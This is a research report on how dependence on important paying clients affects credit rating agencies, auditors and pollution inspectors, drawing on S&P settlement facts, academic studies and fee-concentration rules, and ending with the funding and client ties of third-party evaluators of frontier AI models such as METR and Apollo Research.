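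The agencies' general reluctance to impose expensive downgrades lasted well beyond the crisis. Herpfer and Maturana find no clear change after 2008, or after S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle the government's claims over its mortgage ratings. However, their data end in 2016, less than two years after the settlement, and they did not separately test whether the extra reluctance for profitable clients changed. The Indian data, which begin in 2010, give better evidence that a client's payments were still associated with higher ratings after the crisis.

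Sales of private American mortgage securities almost stopped for years, leaving little to study in the market with the strongest evidence of favours to large issuers. Van Breemen, Fabozzi and Vink (2022), in *Intensified competition and the impact on credit ratings in the RMBS market*, examined mortgage securities from 2017 to 2020, but focused on competition between large and newer agencies, which can loosen ratings for every issuer. Repeating He, Qian and Strahan's test on these later deals would better show whether agencies again favoured the biggest issuers.

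## What internal documents and model checks show about favours to important clients

Bond prices and comparisons between agencies can show that some clients got better ratings, but not why. The reasons sometimes appear in emails, minutes and accounts from former employees. Three American investigations collected this kind of evidence: SEC staff reported on the three big agencies in 2008, a Senate subcommittee reported on the causes of the financial crisis in 2011, and the Department of Justice sued S&P in 2013.

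The firmest evidence came from the government's lawsuit against S&P. According to Dodd Frank Update, the complaint accused S&P of favouring banks over investors to gain revenue and market share. S&P at first replied that the government was taking revenge for its 2011 downgrade of the United States. In 2015 it withdrew that claim and acknowledged a five-page statement of facts, attached to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. No court ruled on the case, and Fortune (2015) reported that the settlement contains no finding that S&P broke the law. Although some of the acknowledged facts are second-hand, such as what colleagues remembered a manager saying, a company rarely accepts damaging facts about itself unless the evidence is good.

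### Threats to take a deal elsewhere

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) quotes two former Moody's managers on the simplest kind of pressure, the risk of losing business to another agency. Both spoke to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the rating of American CDOs backed by mortgages and similar debt, recalled refusing only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt said that underwriters readily threatened to drop an agency to get their way on any disputed point.

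Moody's lost a deal because Kolchinsky refused, and his refusal did not help investors, who were still offered AAA debt. A manager who expects this outcome has little reason to refuse the next banker. A bank could also apply pressure without threatening to leave, by telling one agency that the other's preliminary view was more generous.

In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations listed pressure from investment banks among the causes of inaccurate ratings, along with the agencies' drive for market share, poor models and a shortage of staff. According to Truthout, the subcommittee also found that agencies threatened to fire analysts if they lost lucrative business. An analyst under that threat would depend on a client far more than the agency did.

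Deven Sharma, then president of S&P, told Congress that committees, never individuals, made the firm's rating decisions, and he presented this as one of its main safeguards (*Testimony of Deven Sharma*). A committee does make it harder for a bank to get its way by pressuring one analyst or having that analyst replaced. It gives less protection if commercial managers have already influenced the model the committee uses.

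### Commercial pressure on the rating models

S&P promised in its published code of September 2004 that no existing or potential business relationship would affect a rating. A November 2005 policy forbade employees to influence an analyst by mentioning what a client was worth to the firm.

The SEC staff found that the agencies took no steps to keep market share out of decisions about rating criteria, the general rules behind individual ratings (The D&O Diary, 2008). People involved in the ratings could also take part in fee discussions. SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies* quotes internal emails from the same examination. In one, an employee asked how much business the agency would lose because of a ratings decision. Another was about a meeting to discuss adjusting the criteria for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) because the agency might lose deals.

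According to facts that S&P acknowledged, the firm was updating CDO Evaluator, a computer model it used to rate CDOs, in 2004. The head of its global CDO group, who partly directed the work, knew from experience that the risk of losing revenue affected such updates. He wanted the new version to do little harm to S&P's business in CDOs built from riskier assets, and to raise ratings on deals built from safer assets by two or three notches so that S&P could win more of that market.

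A senior analyst proposed changes that threatened these goals. The head of the group resisted them because he thought S&P would lose market share, and he said another manager did too. In May 2004 he told staff to start testing his own table of default rates with customers, and he said he based this decision partly on business considerations. S&P never adopted the table, so the episode shows that commercial aims entered into the work on the model, but not that a finished model achieved them.

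The following summer, one bank's complaint did influence S&P. S&P planned to release the new version of its model some time after 11 July 2005 and sent information about it to several investment banks. On 18 and 19 July, a Client Value Manager, who handled client relations, passed on the bank's reaction by email. The bank said that S&P's existing model gave the best ratings of the three agencies on CDOs built from certain lower-rated assets. It said S&P would lose this advantage with the new model and wouldn't make up the lost business on safer deals, where Moody's and Fitch could already do better.

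On 20 July the head of the CDO group told her superior that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release while it looked for ways to deal with the negative results. She specifically cited the bank's warning about lost business.

Showing banks a new model isn't improper, since they may spot mistakes in it, but in the emails this bank objected that S&P would lose deals, not that the model measured risk badly. Within two days, a member of the client staff had passed this commercial complaint to the managers who controlled the model. The settlement doesn't name the bank, so there is no way to tell how much of S&P's business it brought.

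The delay let every arranger selling that kind of CDO keep using the more generous model, however many deals it brought S&P. Efing and Hau's comparison would miss a favour shared equally by all clients, and would detect part of this one only if the biggest clients sold more of the deals that the old model rated generously.

### Downgrades that S&P held back

A bank selling new mortgage securities also has an interest in the ratings of old ones, since a wave of downgrades frightens buyers. In November 2006 the head of the S&P group that monitored existing mortgage ratings sent colleagues a spreadsheet called "Subprime_Trouble". In more than half of the subprime deals S&P had rated that year, badly overdue loans already equalled at least a quarter of the cushion beneath the lowest-rated tranche.

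On 7 February 2007 her staff recommended public warnings on tranches from about 30 deals and a close internal watch on tranches from about 20 more. Five days later a committee that included staff who rated new deals approved warnings on only 18 tranches, from 11 deals.

The acknowledged facts give mixed evidence about the reason. The head of the monitoring group wrote immediately afterwards that she was "fine with where we are". But several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives prevented downgrades because they feared for S&P's business. Another manager was told that an executive outside the rating function had decided to allow only "incremental downgrades". When the case ended, US Attorney General Holder said that S&P's leadership had ignored warnings from senior analysts, which fits the colleagues' accounts better than the monitoring head's message.

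By June, S&P's analysts had rerun all 18,000 subprime ratings issued since 1996 and found that, for tranches rated BBB or lower, badly overdue loans on average exceeded the entire cushion. S&P issued warnings on 612 tranches on 10 July. It could have had honest reasons to wait, because an overdue loan is not yet a loss, but its treatment of new CDOs is harder to excuse. Throughout those five months, it kept rating CDOs built largely from subprime securities without changing its CDO criteria to allow for the downgrades its staff expected. This helped any bank that still had CDOs to sell, but none of the acknowledged facts connect it to a particular client.

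### More AAA debt than the model allowed

Documents can show what happened in a few cases, but not how often ratings departed from an agency's own analysis. Griffin and Tang examined this by comparing the AAA share of each CDO with the share that the agency's model supported. Their data covered 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and came from one large agency, which they and Nickerson identify as S&P in a later paper.

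The model simulates defaults among the assets in the CDO and finds a loss so large that the pool is very unlikely to exceed it. If that loss is 30%, the model supports an AAA share of up to 70%. Griffin and Tang call the difference between this figure and the actual AAA share the adjustment. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, an early draft of the study, report these averages:

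| | AAA share supported by the model | Actual AAA share | Adjustment, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CDOs | 63.4% | 75.5% | 12.1 |
| Fifth of CDOs with the least AAA debt under the model | 42.6% | 69.4% | 26.8 |
| Fifth of CDOs with the most AAA debt under the model | about 85% | 85.3% | about 0 |

The adjustment was upward in 84% of cases. On average, it reduced the cushion beneath the AAA debt from 36.6% of the deal to 24.5%. Adjustments were smallest in 2003 and 2004, then grew every year, reaching 18 percentage points in 2007.

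An agency may have good reasons to depart from its model, such as an insurer's guarantee on part of the deal or the good record of the manager who picks the assets. Griffin and Tang tested these and other features and found that they explained very little of the adjustments. For 408 deals, they also had a separate analysis of the deal's cash flows, which might have justified more AAA debt. But the deals that looked stronger in that analysis tended to get smaller adjustments.

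Weak deals got the largest adjustments, which left most CDOs with a similar amount of AAA debt. One would expect this if banks wanted a standard structure and S&P found a way to approve it. It would also happen if S&P's analysts used better information to correct a crude model, but then the adjusted ratings should have held up well, and they didn't. In the draft's estimates, an extra 10 points of adjustment raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by 21% to 38%, depending on the controls. S&P itself made many of those downgrades, so they may partly reflect S&P returning to its own model rather than borrowers defaulting.

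The published version, Griffin and Tang (2012), includes a second discrepancy. S&P set a maximum chance of default for each grade, but before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its AA standard. When both discrepancies are taken into account, the AAA tranches had on average only as much protection as a BBB rating required.

These gaps are much larger than those found in comparisons between clients, but Griffin and Tang weren't studying important clients. None of the explanations tested in the draft measures how much business a bank brought S&P. The closest is the number of earlier deals run by the CDO's manager, which did almost nothing to explain the adjustment. That number is also for the wrong firm, because it was usually the underwriting bank that asked for the rating. The study is good evidence that S&P's CDO ratings were too generous in general, but it doesn't show whether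 S&P treated the biggest banks more generously than the rest.

### One large client or the whole market?

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang attribute the adjustments partly to each agency's attempts to match its rival. They compared S&P's and Moody's assumptions about the same 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of default risk differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of default correlation by 57%. Yet the two nearly always gave AAA ratings to the same tranches.

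Adjustments closed much of the gap between the two agencies' models. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P typically allowed about 7% more than its own model did. Moody's also adjusted towards S&P, but by less. Griffin and colleagues interpret this as catering to the banks. S&P could instead have inferred from Moody's more favourable view that it had missed some strength in the assets. However, larger adjustments again went with worse downgrades later, which suggests that S&P's stricter model results had usually been right.

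Rating shopping alone doesn't explain the pattern well. If banks had simply hidden the worse opinions of honest agencies, CDOs with two AAA ratings should have done better than those with one. In a wider sample of 2,790 CDOs, those rated by both agencies had about 2.7 times the odds of a formal default as those rated by one, after adjusting for the initial yield. Benmelech and Dlugosz found the opposite, but their data stopped before many of the downgrades. Only about a tenth of the CDOs in the wider sample had a single rating, so the comparison depends on a small and perhaps unusual group.

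This kind of catering can happen without large clients, because small banks can also take their deals to the more generous agency. If large clients had extra influence, S&P should have moved further towards Moody's on large clients' deals than on similar deals from smaller banks, but none of these studies made that comparison. It would be difficult to make because a handful of banks arranged nearly all the CDOs. When S&P managers worried about market share, they were in practice worrying about those few banks, even if none had made a threat.

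Former insiders also blamed other things. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, put weak supervision by the SEC first when he listed the causes of the agencies' failure for the Senate (Raiter, 2010, *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*).

The documents are a poor guide to how common favours were. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed hundreds of thousands of them, and investigators naturally publish the most damaging ones. Over about three years, S&P rated more than $2.8 trillion of mortgage securities and $1.2 trillion of CDOs, according to figures from the complaint reported in Financial Advisor. A few emails can't show what happened to an average deal among so many. In the most famous email of the period, an analyst complained that her firm's model missed half the risk in a deal and wrote that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate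 it". The email is strong evidence of low standards, but her complaint was unrelated to who the client was.

In October 2008 Sharma told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence of S&P compromising its standards to please issuers. This seemed correct to Griffin and Tang at the time, because more than two million emails had yielded only a few embarrassing ones. The defence looks weaker now that S&P has acknowledged slowing the release of a model after a bank complained. A small number of written threats also wouldn't prove that pressure was rare. Bankers can make threats by telephone, and an analyst who has seen one deal go to a rival can expect the same to happen to the next without being threatened.

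## Evidence from auditing, and rules that cap one client's share of fees

A company chooses and pays its auditor, much as an issuer chooses and pays its rating agency. DeAngelo argued that a large accounting firm can resist any one client because giving in could lose it many others. But the local office that wins the client also runs the audit and signs the report, and an office may have only a few clients. American audit reports carry the letterhead of the office that wrote them, so researchers can test whether offices are more lenient with the clients they depend on most.

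### Large clients of small offices

Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does size matter?*, examined 6,747 American companies audited by the largest accounting firms in the 1996 financial year. The 499 offices involved averaged 13.5 listed clients, and some had only one. The figures here come from a late draft that Francis (2000) sent to the SEC, which was then proposing to stop auditors selling consulting to the companies they audit.

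The first test used going-concern warnings, which an auditor issues when it seriously doubts that a company can survive another year. Companies that receive one are more likely to change auditors, so an office afraid of losing a big client should be less likely to issue it a warning. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, 224 received a warning. When a client's weight in its auditor's office was 10 percentage points greater, the odds of a warning were about 13% higher, which would raise the average rate from 9.2% to 10.2%. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but the estimate nearly rules out leniency toward bigger clients.

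The second test used accruals, the part of a company's profit that hasn't yet arrived or left as cash. Accruals depend on estimates, so managers can use them to make profits look better or smoother. In a sample of 4,952 companies, unexplained accruals averaged 8.7% of a company's assets, and were about 0.4 percentage points lower when a client's weight in its office was 10 points higher. Both effects are small, but neither points towards favouritism.

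These results are less convincing because of how Reynolds and Francis measured a client's weight. They divided the logarithm of the client's sales by the sum of the logarithms for all the office's listed clients. Suppose an office has one client with sales of $10 billion and nine with $100 million each. The large client gets a weight of about 13%, and each small client gets nearly 10%. If audit fees grew with the square root of sales, the large client would pay 53% of the fees. The measure therefore depends mostly on how many clients an office has, and the results may show that small offices are cautious with all their clients.

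Reynolds and Francis got similar results when they left out the smallest and largest offices, but this only slightly reduces the problem. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) report that a later study, Li (2009), also found stricter reporting on clients that are large for their office.

### Why a large client can make an auditor stricter

Reynolds and Francis attribute their results to the damage a failed audit of a large company would do. Investors lose more money when a large company's accounts turn out to be wrong, and they can sue the auditor for their losses. A lawsuit over a 10% fall in General Motors' market value would have claimed more than any of the big accounting firms earned worldwide in a year. A failed audit also hurts the reputation of the office that did it. Reynolds and Francis cite Wilson and Grimlund (1990), who found that offices responsible for audits the SEC judged deficient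 had more trouble keeping and attracting clients than other offices of the same firm.

The simple condition in the theory section assumed that exposure would harm the agency equally whichever client it had favoured. A bigger client has more to offer, but if the harm grows with the client's size, that client is also more dangerous to favour, so its size may not get it better treatment. This argument is weaker for rating agencies, because American courts had long tended to treat ratings as opinions protected by the right to free speech. An agency that overrated Countrywide's deals in 2006 had less reason to fear being sued by investors than Countrywide's auditor did.

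Even in auditing, an office that is lenient to keep a client gets most of the benefit, while the whole firm bears the cost of any lawsuit. Accounting firms try to correct this by screening out risky clients and by sharing profits across offices, so that a partner gains less from keeping one. In an experiment, Trompeter (1994) found that partners whose pay depended on local profits were less likely to make a client reduce its reported income. *Going-Concern Opinions* (2000), which used real audit reports, found no direct effect of pay plans on warnings that a client might fail, but it found that pay plans and client size interacted.

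### Weaker liability in China

If fear of lawsuits and penalties keeps auditors honest with large clients, the result should change where that fear is weak. Chen, Wu and Sun tested this in *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China* (2010). They measured each client's importance to the individual auditor and to the office, and counted modified opinions, which are reports in which the auditor does not give the accounts a clean approval.

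From 1995 to 2000, individual auditors were less likely to issue modified opinions to their more important clients. From 2001 to 2004, after legal and regulatory changes strengthened investors' position, they were more likely to do so. Chen and colleagues found that records of regulators' sanctions supported this reversal. They conclude that the reforms led auditors to give more weight to the consequences of a compromised audit than to an important client's fees.

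Other things changed in China around 2001, so we can't attribute the reversal to liability alone. But permanent differences between large and small clients, such as large companies having better accounts, can't easily explain it either, because they should have had the same effect in both periods. The results also differed between individual auditors and offices, so a study of offices alone could miss favours that individuals grant.

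Reforms may not have removed the problem entirely. In *Client importance and audit quality*, Chen, Li and Chi measured the quality of Chinese partners' audits by the corrections that auditors made to clients' draft accounts. These corrections are normally confidential, and they may reveal more than the final report because most disputes end before it appears. Audit quality was lower for clients that mattered more to the partner.

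### Andersen and Enron

The American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, about half for the audit and half for other work. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, so Enron supplied roughly 0.6% of it. By DeAngelo's reasoning, Andersen had a strong reason to refuse Enron a favour, because the revenue it stood to lose was more than 150 times what Enron paid.

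Enron was the biggest client of Andersen's Houston office, and David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, worked on little else. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to a record of the meeting, its fees might reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept Enron, and the following month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an accounting specialist who had objected to some of its methods, Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

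Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded documents about the audit, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen, which once employed about 85,000 people, had lost its clients and all but disappeared.

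A client that provides well under 1% of a firm's revenue can therefore matter a great deal to the people who decide on its accounts, so its share of the whole firm's revenue is a poor guide to its influence. Lawsuits and the loss of its reputation did destroy Andersen, as the theory predicts, but that prospect didn't make the Houston office strict in time. This one case can't show how auditors usually behave, and Reynolds and Francis's averages may be right about most offices.

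The same could be true of a rating agency. In the S&P documents, the head of the CDO group worried about its market share, and a bank that provided a small share of S&P's revenue could have provided a large share of that group's revenue.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Studies of auditors and rating agencies mostly compare clients that differ in many ways besides their importance. An experiment in Gujarat, India, avoided this problem by changing auditors' incentives at random. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

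The sample had 473 plants, mostly textile factories. About half carried on as before, choosing their own auditor and paying about $480 on average. That was less than an honest audit cost at most of these plants, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements they reported. The other plants entered a new system for two years:

1. The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
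2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever it reported. This covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these checks but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

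Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors there. Duflo and colleagues could then compare false reporting in the two groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

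| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest firms. In response, plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

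This is the strongest evidence in any of these fields that an inspector's incentives can change what it reports, because plants were chosen at random for the new system. But the experiment doesn't show the effect of client concentration. Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the results can't show how much of the effect came from assigning auditors at random, from better pay or from repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying for accuracy added to the effect in the second year, but it doesn't come from a randomized comparison.

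The experiment also did not vary how much of an auditor's income came from one plant. Existing rules let an audit team take up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team might get about 7% of its audit income from each, yet false reports were common. An auditor known for leniency could win work from many small plants, just as Bouvard and Levy's certifier could gain from leniency without any large client. Auditors would still have had this incentive if each team's work had been split among twice as many plants.

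The new system made the auditors' income more concentrated, since one fund paid for all its audits. This did no harm because the fund had no stake in a favourable reading. Dependence on a single payer seems dangerous mainly when the payer wants a particular answer.

Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia (2011), which compared credit ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by issuers appeared to have more business at stake.

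### What the law requires

Regulators mostly still let the inspected party pay, but several limit how much an agency or auditor may earn from one client. In the United States, SEC Rule 17g-5(c)(1) sets the limit for rating agencies registered with the SEC, including Moody's, S&P and Fitch (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). European law has a disclosure rule for rating agencies and a separate regulation for auditors, and accountants also have an international code of ethics.

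| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17g-5(c)(1) | A client supplied 10% or more of the agency's total net revenue in its last financial year | The agency may not issue or maintain a rating that the client requested |
| EU regulation on rating agencies | A rated entity or related third party supplies more than 5% of annual revenue | The agency must publish its name |
| EU Audit Regulation | A listed company, bank or insurer pays more than 15% of the auditor's total fees in each of three consecutive years | The auditor must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee |
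| International ethics code for accountants | A client of public interest, such as a listed company, pays more than 15% of the firm's total fees in each of two consecutive years | The firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before it gives its opinion |

Only the SEC rule forbids the work once a client crosses the threshold. It counts everything the client pays, net of rebates, including payments for services other than ratings. The rule looks at the last completed year, so an agency can still rate a client that grows past 10% during the current one. Agencies must also give the SEC a yearly list of their 20 largest issuers and subscribers, with the revenue from each, but they can ask the SEC to keep the list confidential. The SEC can therefore calculate the client shares that researchers have had to estimate.

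The rules for auditors become stricter if the dependence continues. Under the EU regulation, the client's audit committee must then decide whether the auditor may stay, for at most two more years. Under the international code, the firm must resign after five years above 15%, unless there is a compelling public-interest reason to stay and a regulator or professional body agrees. For clients that aren't of public interest, the code sets the threshold at 30% over five years and requires an outside review rather than resignation.

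The EU's 5% rule only requires rating agencies to disclose which clients supply more than 5% of their annual revenue. Capital Intelligence (2025), a small agency, disclosed that Rawabi Holding Company had exceeded that threshold in 2024. Readers of Rawabi's rating can take this into account, but the notice doesn't give the exact share, so they can't tell whether it was 6% or 60%, which would be a much greater risk.

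All these thresholds apply to the whole firm, and Enron would not have exceeded any of them because it provided only 0.6% of Andersen's revenue. The ethics code directs firms to consider whether a client is a large part of one partner's or one office's revenue, but it sets no figure. An Australian auditing standard that Reynolds and Francis quote warned against an office regularly depending on one client and suggested 15% as a rough limit.

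### Exemptions for small agencies

The 10% rule is hardest for small agencies to meet. If all of an agency's revenue came from clients requesting ratings, it would need at least eleven of them to comply, because ten equal clients would each supply exactly 10%, which is already too much. A new agency may start with two or three clients. Strict enforcement would protect Moody's, S&P and Fitch from competitors, so the SEC has repeatedly granted exemptions.

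The SEC granted the first exemption in February 2008, within a year of the rule. Its *Order Granting Temporary Exemption of LACE Financial Corp* (2008) dealt with a conflict of interest in LACE's ratings of asset-backed securities. In June the SEC (2008) exempted Realpoint on the condition that it disclose that it had earned more than 10% of its 2007 net revenue from one client that paid for a rating. The investment research company Morningstar bought Realpoint in 2010 and renamed it, and the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemption of Morningstar Credit Ratings, LLC* (2012) gave the agency another exemption in March 2012.

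The SEC later extended exemptions for Morningstar and another newer agency, Kroll, so that they could expand beyond securities backed by commercial mortgages, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Grants Two Rating Agencies Temporary Exemptions from Conflicts of Interest Rule*. The orders still limited how much each agency could earn from a single client. SEC Commissioner Aguilar noted that the orders set no clear timetable for compliance. He expected both agencies to try in good faith to comply within two years, and the limit to decrease if they needed more time (FindKnowDo, *SEC Commissioner Aguilar Issues Statement Warning the Rating Agencies*).

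In March 2026, however, the SEC refused a temporary exemption to Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). Egan-Jones said the dispute arose because a client had asked for an unusually large number of ratings in November 2025.

Exemptions ease the rule for the agencies that depend most on one client, where pressure should in theory be greatest. There is a reasonable case for this, since small agencies need a chance to get started and more competition could help issuers. But more competition also gives clients more places to take their business, and requiring an exempt agency to disclose the conflict doesn't make it less dependent on the client.

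### Would the 10% cap have stopped the mortgage favours?

The SEC adopted its rule in June 2007, in *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations*, so it wasn't in force during the boom. A rough calculation shows whether it would have restrained the largest mortgage issuers. He and colleagues estimated favours for an issuer with 10% of mortgage deals. By the same method that gave 2.6% of Moody's revenue for an average top-ten issuer, with structured finance at 44% of revenue, this larger issuer's deals would have supplied

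0.10 × 0.44 = 0.044,

or about 4% of Moody's revenue, less than half the cap.

This assumes that all of Moody's structured finance revenue came from mortgage deals, although some came from CDOs and other securities. If only half came from mortgages, the issuer's share falls to 2.2%. The calculation also assumes equal fees per deal, so a volume discount would lower the share further.

The true share could be higher if either of two other assumptions is wrong. The basic calculation assumes that Moody's rated the same proportion of this issuer's deals as of everyone else's. If Moody's rated all of this issuer's deals but only two-thirds of the others, the issuer would supply 14% of Moody's mortgage fees and 6.3% of its revenue. The calculation also assumes that the issuer paid Moody's for nothing else, but the SEC rule would count fees for other services, such as rating CDOs or the issuer's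 own bonds. To reach the cap, the issuer in the basic calculation would need to spend more on these other services than on its mortgage ratings.

Some large bank may have accounted for more than 10% of Moody's fees, and another agency may have relied more on one client. But a typical large mortgage issuer's share was probably well below 10%, so the higher yields and steeper losses that He and colleagues found on large issuers' tranches arose at shares the rule allows. If these reflect favours to large issuers, the cap would have prevented few of them.

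A lower cap would have caught more of these issuers, but it would have burdened small agencies even more. A fixed cap also doesn't adjust for booms, when agencies are less likely to be caught doing a client a favour, so even clients far below 10% of fees may be large enough to get one.

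## What AI evaluators depend on developers for

The ten largest issuers sold about 60% of private mortgage deals during the boom. Third-party evaluators, which test AI models or review their makers' safety claims, have even fewer potential clients, because only a handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable models. These developers also do most of the testing themselves.

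*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. It traces each evaluation to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 run by outside organisations, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and it is more concentrated than chance would produce.

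These figures include only what evaluators and funders disclose. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers, so developers may use more outside evaluators than the count shows. The count also gives a two-day check the same weight as a two-month investigation, so it can't show any developer's client share.

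Some repetition is inevitable in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety testing of frontier AI.

### Donors, clients and taxpayers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, relies on donations. It names many of its donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. It earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but it has not accepted funding from any AI company.

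Measured by fees, then, every developer's client share at METR is zero. But developers give METR free tokens, the units of text they normally charge customers for, and METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR describes the amount as significant but doesn't give its value. If a nonprofit raised $20 million in donations and used $5 million worth of free tokens, developers would be supplying a fifth of its resources, even though it could truthfully say that none of them had paid it.

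Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive people, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The payment can't depend on the result, and Apollo won't take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a developer don't take part in evaluating that developer.

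These terms are stricter than the rating agencies' terms during the mortgage boom, but evaluators still want to win the next contract. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may end up as rubber stamps.

Apollo Research's published norms don't break down its revenue, so outsiders can't calculate what share comes from each developer. Apollo reports that it ran evaluations for all the major AI labs in 2025, which suggests that it doesn't rely on a single client. But Brundage and colleagues put its staff at 15 to 20, and one contract can matter a lot to an organisation of that size. For example, an evaluator with 20 employees who each cost $250,000 a year would need $5 million a year, and a $500,000 contract would cover a tenth of that.

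In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social mission. It said it made the change because it expected to have trouble meeting growing demand as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo is also building software to monitor AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and wants its first customers to be companies at the forefront of making or using them. A developer could therefore pay Apollo for monitoring software as well as for tests, much as the Indian companies in Baghai and Becker's study bought advice from the agencies that rated them. Apollo has tried to limit this conflict of interest by running a separate product team and reserving board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders.

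Other private evaluators disclose less about their finances or work differently. Brundage and colleagues mention Irregular, which sometimes publishes details of its evaluations, but these don't include what each client pays, and each client's share of Irregular's revenue is not public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also does paid work for partners. Epoch AI's *Support us* says that the group charges at least as much as industry consultants and promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreements with industry.

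Governments can pay for evaluations with taxpayers' money instead of developers', so client share doesn't apply to them. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has much less. Both have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. The British institute publishes more about its methods and findings than other governments do, though still a limited amount. A government may still have its own reasons to stay on good terms with developers, such as attracting investment.

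Advising developers can also make it harder for an evaluator to criticise them. Apollo Research has advised one lab on the part of its safety policy that deals with deceptive models, and METR has advised several developers on their policies. An evaluator that helped write a policy may be slow to find it inadequate, even if it wasn't paid for the advice.

### Donors who own part of a developer

A donor may hold shares in a developer and lose money if an evaluator's findings delay the developer's next model. This can matter even if the donor never complains, because an evaluator that knows where its donors' wealth comes from can guess which findings would upset them.

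METR guards against part of this risk by refusing donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. But former employees and outside investors who hold shares in a developer have much the same interest in its success, and the rule on METR's funding page doesn't mention them. METR also promises that its reports on companies will disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove.

Apollo's first funding came partly from a foundation, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. Since becoming a company, Apollo has named several of its investors, including the fund 50Y. The names don't show what else the investors own, so readers can't tell whether those investors would gain from a developer's success. Epoch AI has a more direct stake because it invests some of its own money in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It discloses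 these investments, and a diversified portfolio would lose little from one negative report about one company.

These ties probably matter less than a client's fees. Many foundations give to AI safety groups because they worry about the technology, so they may welcome a critical report. They also don't choose which evaluator tests a particular model, whereas a paying developer can.

Donations are also unpredictable and too small to support the evaluation that governments and the public want, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*. For example, Apollo Research wrote in its *18 Month Update* (2024) that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time and that it was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million a year.

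### Two developers in nearly all of METR's partnerships

Dependence on particular developers is easiest to examine at METR, because it publishes a list of its risk assessments and marks whether each one involved a company. In late September 2026, its *Featured Research* had 22 such entries.

| Companies that took part | Number of assessments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | 9 |
| Anthropic alone | 7 |
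| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 1 |
| None | 3 |

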